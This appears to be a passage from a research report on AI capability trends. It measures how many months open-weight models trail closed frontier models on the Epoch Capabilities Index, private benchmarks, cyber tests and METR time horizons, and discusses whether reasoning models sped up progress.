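| AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold | 7 months | Outline of the design | 64 chips for four weeks | 80 against 90 |
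| o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | General approach and scores | $0.3 million, plus a $6 million base model | Level in mathematics, behind on facts |
| R1 | Light-R1 and similar models | about 3 months | Weights, recipe and full reasoning | – | Level with DeepSeek's small model, below R1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | The model's outputs | – | Slightly better on SemiAnalysis's measure |

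Meta had to train a huge model from scratch, while DeepSeek already had a base model of the right size, and the reasoning stage added only about 5% to its cost. Without that base model, DeepSeek would have needed much longer. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that training the base model took about two months, excluding any preparation.

Meta's 23-month lag behind GPT-3 mostly reflects when the company decided to start working on a copy. The project took about 78 days to produce a trained model and roughly four more months to reach publication, so Meta must have started well over a year after GPT-3 came out. DeepSeek, by contrast, had developed its training algorithm before OpenAI announced o1, so its four-month lag leaves out some of the work.

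Other reasonable comparisons give a much smaller change. The fastest known follower took seven months after GPT-3 and four after o1. If an open model has to match o1 on SemiAnalysis's broader measure, the lag falls from 23 months to 8.5. Replication may well have become faster, since tools have improved and more companies now have strong base models to build on. But we can't tell how much faster from two cases that differ so much in difficulty. An insight that required an entirely new and very expensive training run could still take a year or more to replicate.

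## Benchmark gaps between leaders and followers

Benchmarks measure every tested model the same way, including the many whose development nobody has studied. Researchers mostly use the scores to compare open-weight models with closed ones, because developers lose control of a capability when they openly release a model that has it.

### Calculating the lag

To find the follower lag of an open-weight model with score $S$ and release date $D$, look for the earliest closed model that scored at least $S$ and subtract its release date from $D$:

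$$\text{lag} = D - \min\{d_c : S_c \ge S\}$$

where $S_c$ is the score of a closed model and $d_c$ its release date. On a chart of scores over time, this is the horizontal distance from the open model back to the closed frontier. The vertical distance is the number of points between the best closed and the best open model on a given day. A new closed model increases the vertical gap immediately but leaves the lag alone, because it doesn't change when closed models first reached the open model's level.

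Starting from the open model also avoids truncation, because every open model already has a lag on the day it comes out. However, the calculation only measures how old the capabilities of today's open models are, not how long open models will take to match today's best closed models.

A single benchmark is a poor basis for comparisons over several years, because new models soon come close to full marks. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

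$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - b)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. On a benchmark with $a = 0.2$, for example, a model whose capability equals the difficulty would score 50%, and one that is eight points stronger would score about 83%. The fit can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. The scale itself is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

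In the table that Epoch AI published in May 2026, GLM-5.1, an open-weight model that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released on 7 April 2026, has a score of 149.94. The first closed model to score as high was OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier on 7 August 2025, with 150.00. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 13 days after GLM-5.1, with a score of 151.60. The first closed model to match it was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier on 18 November 2025, with 153.45. Kimi K2.6 scored less than two points higher than GLM-5.1, but its lag was three months shorter.

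The score gap changed less. The best closed model in early April, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 7.8 points ahead of GLM-5.1 and 6.1 ahead of Kimi K2.6. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which brought the gap back to almost 7.8 points.

The table lists no earlier closed model that matches either model. The closest are o3-pro, released in June 2025 with a score of 148.13, and GPT-5 Pro, released that October with a score of 150.21. But the table has no score for Grok 4 Heavy, which xAI announced in July 2025. If that model was as good as GPT-5, GLM-5.1's lag was nearly nine months.

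### What the error bars do

The scores are much less precise than two decimal places suggest. GLM-5.1's confidence interval runs from 147.55 to 157.07. At the bottom of that range, the first closed model to match it would be o3-pro, from ten months earlier. At the top, it would be GPT-5.4 Pro, from one month earlier. If GLM-5.1 had scored just 0.07 points higher, at 150.01, it would have passed GPT-5, and the first closed model to match it would have been GPT-5 Pro, from six months earlier.

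The range of one to ten months overstates the uncertainty, because the models' errors are partly shared. Most of the recent leading models have intervals that extend about three points below their estimated scores and seven or eight above, which suggests that much of the uncertainty applies to the top of the scale as a whole.

To estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones, Epoch AI draws many random samples of the benchmark scores, refits the index to each sample and compares an open model with a closed one within it. It treats the open model as having plausibly caught up if that model beats the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. Epoch AI repeated this calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months.

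This rule favors open models because it counts two models as matched unless there is clear evidence that they differ. A noisier index would therefore tend to produce a shorter lag. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

The vertical gap supports the longer figure. It averaged eight points over the same period, with a 90% confidence interval of seven to 11. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. At that rate, it takes nearly seven months to gain eight points. Six months is therefore probably a better estimate for early 2026 than the four months in Epoch AI's headline.

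### Estimates of the general lag

Several other groups have estimated the lag with different tests. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, used 18 benchmarks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a single open-weight model in detail for CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) relies on work by METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. A list of findings in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test in which models had to reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The newest estimate, from 3 December 2026, is by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

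| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Dborin | June 2026 | Average over 18 benchmarks | just under 5 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, across several subjects | 6 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
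| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Part of the disagreement comes from the timing of releases. By the simple rule, without allowance for error, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's table was more than nine months behind on 26 January 2026. Kimi K2.5 came out the next day and cut the lag to under six months. The lag then grew by a day every day until it passed eight months in April, when Kimi K2.6 reduced it to five. An estimate made on the day of a strong open release therefore measures the lag at its shortest, while a daily average also includes the days until the next such release. CAISI's six months is a release-day figure, so it implies a longer average lag than a six-month figure in Epoch AI's series would.

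The measured gap also depends on which index is used, and it can change when the index's makers refit it. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 134.84 and was ten months behind o1-mini, the first closed model to match it. In the May 2026 table, the same model scored 140.60, which put it a little under seven months behind o1.

Points are also hard to compare across editions. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 was almost six points in the October 2025 edition but less than three in the May 2026 edition. So the increase in the average vertical gap, from seven points to eight, is not good evidence that open models fell further behind.

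Cloutier and colleagues object to using one set of benchmarks for all years, because people design each benchmark around what models can nearly do at the time. A new test can't rank old models that all fail it. The ECI partly avoids this problem by linking tests of different difficulty, but it covers only skills that someone has tested, and the mix of skills changes as new benchmarks arrive.

### Public and private tests

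Open-weight models trail closed ones by more on benchmarks that keep their questions secret. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, the leading open models were about 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. Each lag is the time between a closed model first passing a score threshold on a benchmark and an open model passing the same threshold. The thresholds were usually five percentage points apart, which produced about 110 lags.

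Contamination could explain the difference. If a developer trains a model on web pages that include a benchmark's questions and answers, the model can score well by memorizing them. A developer can also tune a model to a public test by trying many versions and keeping whatever raises the score. Companies with closed models can do both too, but the largest have many paying customers and can learn from their use where a model fails, so they may rely less on public scores.

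However, the private tests differ from the public ones in other ways. All three benchmarks in the comparison's reasoning category were private, so open models might simply be worse at that kind of reasoning. To protect their questions, some testers run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep data, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. A few of the private tests were not completely private. OpenAI had access to material from one of them, the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and any advantage from this would make open models look further behind than they are.

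CAISI's tests rule out some of these explanations. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the model was working properly. It also wrote a private benchmark, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
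| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |

The ratio of passed to failed test cases is a fairer comparison than the difference in percentage points, because the easier test leaves less room to improve. GPT-5.5's ratio was about five times GLM-5.2's on PortBench but only 1.4 times on SWE-Bench Verified, as one would expect if Z.ai had tuned its model to the public test. But Opus 4.8's ratio was about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, which suggests no such tuning. The two benchmarks also involve different kinds of programming, so GPT-5.5 may just be unusually good at rewriting programs.

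On PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. Z.ai, the model's developer, placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. On this kind of software engineering task, the lag was therefore at least twice what Z.ai's description implied.

A better test would be to write one large benchmark, publish a random half of the questions and keep the rest secret. If, a year later, open models lagged further on the secret questions than on the published ones, differences in subject matter could not explain it. Until someone runs this test, the safest reading is that public benchmarks understate the lag by an uncertain amount. Epoch AI also thinks its estimate of the lag may be too low, both for this reason and because companies sometimes don't release their best models.

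### Cyber skills

Government testers have looked most closely at cybersecurity, where attackers could misuse an open release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked it since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2 trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

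The two ends of AISI's range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. AISI also tested models on multi-step attacks against simulated company networks. On one with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the 32-step attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier in cyber skills even at release.

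Open models may therefore be further behind on long attacks than on individual skills. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from only a few simulations. It also couldn't tell whether the models stopped because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan.

CAISI used different benchmarks and also placed GLM-5.2's cyber skills level with those of Opus 4.6. Three months later, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a longer lag. It used a version of the ECI for cybersecurity and put GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on that index, six to seven months behind. The tests were different, so these results don't prove that the lag had grown, but closed models had made an unusually large jump in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI had warned that its July results couldn't predict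 whether open models would repeat that jump.

Open models are often cheaper to run by the time they catch up. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The equivalent figures for Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were $12.50 and $0.28.

An open model can also be dangerous while it is well behind the frontier. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This cost roughly $1,000 per release.

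### Consumer hardware

The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, so a capability can be free to download long before most people can run it at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a single top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 lagged the frontier by six to 12 months. Its earlier estimate for open-weight models of any size was five to 22 months.

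The ECI table from May 2026 allows a rough update of the lag. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted service based on a 35-billion-parameter model, scored 144.88 in February 2026. Epoch AI had counted models with up to 40 billion parameters as small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card. The first closed model to score as high was Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 months earlier, so the lag was still within the range for 2025. The hosted service may perform slightly better than the model would on a home computer.

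Developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, as Epoch AI points out, so the lag in everyday use is probably longer than the lag on benchmarks. Small models can also store fewer facts, which a score based mainly on reasoning problems would not show.

This lag affects efforts to restrict a capability differently from the general lag. A government can ask cloud companies to watch for misuse of a large open model because few users have their own servers, but this doesn't work for a model that runs on a gaming computer.

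### Whether the lag is shrinking

The published averages use different rules and periods, so they can't settle whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI's May 2026 table makes a more consistent comparison possible. Eleven open-weight models in it set a new record for open models from July 2024 onwards, and the simple rule gives these lags:

| Open-weight model | Release | ECI | First closed match | Lag (months) |
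|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.05 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.40 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 131.15 | o1-preview | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.13 | o1-preview | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.86 | o1 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 142.19 | o1 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | July 2025 | 145.81 | o3 | 3.3 |
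| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.46 | o3 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.22 | GPT-5 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.94 | GPT-5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.60 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 |

The first five lags average 2.3 months and the last six average 5.8 months. Individual figures could easily be wrong by several months, but the increase is large and appears in most of the later models. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the lag follows the same pattern on both public and private tests. It was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

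The trend in the lag depends heavily on the starting date. In June 2024 the best open-weight model was Qwen2-72B, with a score of 125.71, and the first closed model to match it was the original GPT-4, released 15 months earlier. If the series starts there, the lag falls sharply and then rises part of the way back. Most of the catching up happened within a few weeks in the summer of 2024, when Meta released a much larger model than it had before.

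Other measures show open models still catching up after that. On the main index from Artificial Analysis, the lag shrank steadily from the summer of 2024. Partly as a joke, Dborin fitted a straight line to that trend and projected that open models would draw level on 3 December 2026. The average lag across all 18 benchmarks was almost flat. Much of the improvement had come in coding, so an index that weighted coding heavily would show more catching up than a broad average. On the date Dborin had projected, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

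Mozilla gives another reason to expect convergence. The length of tasks that open models can handle doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But faster doubling over a short period may reflect only one or two strong releases, and Dborin's line shows how wrong such a projection can be.

AISI's cyber results and the halving that Cloutier and colleagues describe also point to a shorter lag. AISI's evidence is stronger because AISI used similar private tests in both years, but it covers only one field. Raschka's 93-day figure may mean that the general lag shortened again in the second half of 2026. But it is based on a single model and a different measure from the ECI, so it can't be added to the series above.

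The evidence therefore doesn't support a steady decline in the lag. Since the summer of 2024, the general lag has mostly stayed between one and eight months, and as measured by the ECI it was longer in early 2026 than at the start of 2025. It may have fallen since, but a few strong releases could account for that. Developers of open models keep up partly because they can learn from closed models, including by distillation, so a shorter lag would not necessarily mean that they had become better at research.

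Rival companies' closed models usually catch up sooner than open-weight models. In the same table, another company first matched o1, o3 and GPT-5 after about three months each, and OpenAI matched Gemini 3 Pro after 23 days. A policy that depends on only one company having a capability may therefore remain useful for less time than the open-weight figures suggest.

### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

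If the frontier rises at a steady rate $v$ and open models stay a time $L$ behind, the vertical gap is

$$G = vL$$

so the gap grows whenever the frontier speeds up, even if the lag stays the same. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with six points a year for models without such training. At six points a year, a lag of four months is worth two points. At 14 points a year it is worth 4.7.

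The difference is easier to picture in terms of tasks. If closed models double the length of task they can handle every 5.5 months, a lag of 4.4 months means that they can always handle tasks

$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

times as long as open models can. When closed models manage one-hour tasks, open models manage about 34 minutes, so the difference is less than half an hour. When closed models manage 12 hours, which is roughly what Mozilla reports for Opus 4.6, open models manage about seven. The lag is the same in both cases, but in the second a company that can use only open models has to do without five hours of uninterrupted work, or find a way to split the job into smaller pieces.

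## Benchmark trends after an insight: the case of reasoning models

If an insight sets off a wave of capability gains, scores on many benchmarks should start rising faster soon after it. Reasoning models are the best test of this so far. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, so the start date is clear and there are more than two years of results since. The overall trend steepens around that time, but the size and date of the change depend on the benchmark and on the kind of curve fitted to the scores.

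### Four measures and eight curves

The most thorough study is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which examined four measures. The first was the ECI, extended back to March 2022. The second was the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can handle. On a logarithmic scale, steady doubling appears as a straight line. The other two were indices built with the same kind of formula as the ECI. One covered mathematics, from school competitions to research-level problems, and the other was based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine learning problems.

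Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, with $t$ standing for time:

| Curve | Formula | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | Constant speed |
| Two separate lines | $a_1 + b_1t$ and $a_2 + b_2t$ | One speed for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with at most one break | Two joined lines, if the data favour a break | One change of speed at most |
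| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Speed rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | Acceleration that depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Speed rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Infinite capability at date $t_0$ |

A flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on later data. It fitted each curve to the scores available by a cutoff date (June 2024 at the earliest for the ECI), measured the curve's prediction error over the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. It also tried four ways of preparing the data, including using only record-setting models and filling in the days between records so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

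The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all accelerated. Across the three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the scores don't show whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating. These two possibilities soon lead to very different forecasts.

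The two-line curve also had an advantage because Epoch AI already knew that reasoning models had done well when it chose to split the data there. No test on later data can remove that advantage.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted scores best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But the WeirdML data covers only about a year before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

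### A break before the first reasoning model

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI tried to estimate when progress sped up. Of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to these records, trying 5,000 dates for the point where they met. The best fit put that point at 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year afterwards, an acceleration of nearly 90%. The same method applied to METR's time horizon gave an acceleration of 40% in October 2024.

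The ECI estimate of April 2024 is awkwardly early, five months before o1-preview came out. The date is imprecise because it is based on only 17 records, but even the latest date in Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval (17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024) is about three weeks before the release.

A better explanation is that the two lines had to meet. The later study found that reasoning models brought a jump as well as a faster trend, and two joined lines cannot jump. To reach the higher level in time, the steeper line has to start early. If the frontier jumps by $J$ points and its speed changes from $s_1$ to $s_2$, the old and new lines cross

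$$\frac{J}{s_2 - s_1}$$

years before the jump. With Epoch AI's two speeds and a jump of three points, that is 3 / 7.1 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months. A modest jump in September 2024 could therefore produce a fitted break in April. Resampling the data doesn't help, because each new fit has the same restriction.

The jump was probably at least that large, because in Epoch AI's May 2026 table DeepSeek's R1 is 6.7 points ahead of V3, which shares its base model. At the old rate, the frontier would have taken nearly ten months to rise that far.

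One doubtful record probably also made the fitted break somewhat earlier. Epoch AI's data for the earlier analysis listed Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.32 and a release date of May 2024. In the May 2026 edition, no closed model released before o1-preview scored as high as 131.15, so Epoch AI had either lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score or moved its release date later.

Some of the improvement in spring 2024 was real, however, and did not come from reasoning models. The frontier had risen by less than one point in the year after GPT-4. It then rose by more than three points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June. OpenAI was presumably working on reasoning before it announced o1, but an unreleased model can't raise a frontier of released models unless its outputs help train them. Epoch AI's data can't show whether that happened.

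Epoch AI points to other changes in the same months, including greater use of computation when models answer questions and heavier use of reinforcement learning late in training. Both overlap with reasoning but are not identical to it. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. That makes it hard to separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of other changes at the leading companies.

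Even a sharp acceleration in benchmark progress takes time to recognise. If progress speeds up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, the new trend is only 3.6 points above the old one after six months, not much more than the usual error in a leading model's score. A sudden jump in scores shows up sooner, but at first it looks the same as one unusually good model.

### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its measure works. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. It then runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success:

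$$p(T) = \frac{1}{1 + (T/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $T$ is the length of the task for a person, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off with length, and $h$ is the time horizon, at which the chance is 50%. The horizon describes how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can work unattended. It is also an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

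In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced some of the tasks and added more long ones. This made the bend sharper.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 2019–2025 figure for the new tasks uses old results for models from before 2023. The other figures fell because the new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The apparent acceleration in progress therefore depends partly on the choice of tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

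The trend is less sensitive to errors in the human completion times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

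Equal ratios on METR's scale also don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. A model can therefore go from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

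This probably did not create a false bend, since correcting the scale would likely make the acceleration look larger. In the METR data that Epoch AI used, the best horizon rose from about five minutes in March 2023 to 30 minutes in October 2024, a sixfold increase in 19 months over the easy part of the scale. It then rose almost tenfold in 13 months, to nearly five hours, over the hard part.

Reasoning models also raised scores on METR's tasks later than on the ECI. The o1 models set an ECI record on the day they were released, four points above the previous one. On METR's tasks, o1-preview had a time horizon of 22 minutes, barely more than the 19 minutes of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes that October. Reasoning models took a clear lead only with the full o1 in December, at 39 minutes, and o3 in April 2025,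 at 91. DeepSeek's models fit this pattern, since R1's horizon was 27 minutes and V3's was 18, a much smaller gain than on the ECI. The first reasoning model therefore had an immediate effect on the ECI record, while a visible effect on METR's tasks took three to seven months.

### Why the gains cluster in mathematics and programming

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answers, as in DeepSeek's training of R1. Companies can produce many of these checks for mathematics and programming, but not for choosing a research direction, where experts disagree and a mistake may take months to become clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes substantial gains from reasoning systems in hard mathematics, programming and science.

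The benchmarks have the same bias. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that accelerated lean heavily towards mathematics and programming, and METR's tasks have results that a program can mark. These benchmarks are good evidence of follow-on gains in this kind of work, but they can't show how far the gains extend beyond it. WeirdML's tasks are also marked automatically, yet its trend is flat, which suggests that automatic marking is not enough to produce such gains. Much of the gain may depend on letting a model test its work and try again many times.

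METR has found exponential trends in other fields too, though with very different time horizons. Models do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole than when it uses automatic tests.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

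Evidence from inside AI companies supports the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that benchmark-based horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from ECI scores, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a conversion error is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

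It is therefore safer to claim a wave of gains in mathematics, programming and similar work than a general one. Even gains limited to these fields can have wide effects, because programming is a large part of AI research.

### A steady trend over decades

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) found roughly constant exponential growth over much longer periods. The yearly numbers of AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten years. Douglas and Verstyuk also built an index from 8,858 task-dataset pairs. It rises when a model sets a new record or researchers introduce a new benchmark, and it has doubled every two and a half to three years. The "AI winters" of the 1970s to 1990s, when funding fell and research stalled, do not stand out from the long trend.

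They explain this with a standard formula from economics:

$$Y = A K^{0.2} L^{0.8}$$

where $Y$ is research output, $K$ is the stock of computing power, $L$ is the number of researchers and $A$ is productivity. They took the exponent of 0.2 from the share of income that does not go to employees in American research companies, instead of choosing it to fit the AI data. Computing power has doubled about every two years. Because its exponent is one fifth, it contributes one doubling of output every ten years, the rate at which papers and patents have grown.

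These results are compatible with Epoch AI's. The index has 14 yearly values, starting around 2009, so it ends before the first reasoning model. It also measures something different, because new benchmarks raise it even if models have not become more capable. Douglas and Verstyuk themselves report faster growth in recent years, which they attribute partly to AI's rising share of all computing.

A long trend can also stay steady while progress repeatedly speeds up and slows down. Suppose a new insight arrives every four years, and capability then rises by 15 points a year for two years and five points a year for the next two. If one such insight arrived in 2024, data from the next four years would show progress slowing to a third of its initial speed halfway through. Over 20 years, capability would rise by 200 points and never be more than five points from a straight line, and deviations that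 small are easy to miss in yearly data.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) separates the progress of base models from the gains due to reasoning training, and suggests that the reasoning gains could soon level off. Exponential progress would then continue only if new breakthroughs kept arriving.

### The frontier in 2026

Frontier scores on the ECI showed no sign of a slowdown or a second acceleration through April 2026. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, the frontier rose by about six points between Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. That is about 14 points a year, the same rate as since the first reasoning models appeared.

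By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That doubling time is between METR's January estimates of 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024, although the tasks have changed.

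There is some evidence of a second bend at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data, much of which Anthropic did not allow it to publish. Its main finding, as Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, was that progress on Anthropic's own version of the ECI was about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies.

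As with o1, it is hard to distinguish a jump from a faster trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no change in speed afterwards. Mowshowitz thinks unreleased models rule this out, and including them gives an acceleration of about 1.9 times. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep also fitted well.

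METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If that is right, benchmark scores can start rising faster without a new insight comparable to reasoning, because a tool that speeds up all kinds of research has the same effect.

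## Training experiments: why one insight keeps paying off for years

Training experiments can separate the effect of a better method from that of a bigger budget, which benchmark trends can't do because newer models usually have both. These experiments suggest that some insights improve large models much more than small ones. People who already know about such an insight may therefore have to wait years for enough computation to benefit from it fully.

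### Efficiency gains estimated from past models

The *compute-efficiency gain* is the factor by which a better method cuts the training computation needed for a given performance. If a new method needs 2 × 10¹⁹ operations to do what used to take 10²⁰, its gain is five. A developer who keeps using 10²⁰ operations gets a model that used to require 5 × 10²⁰.

Most estimates of this gain come from comparing existing models. In image recognition, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. Anson Ho and colleagues did the same for language in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), using hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain each year, and that the gain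 was 22,000-fold in total. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* later estimated a yearly gain of about sixfold, using capability scores instead of how well models predict text.

In February 2026, Epoch AI reviewed these estimates together with one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), who used a different statistical model.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anson Ho and colleagues | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
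| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, direct comparison of models | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Epoch AI's best guess, including later training stages | 10 | 2 to 50 |

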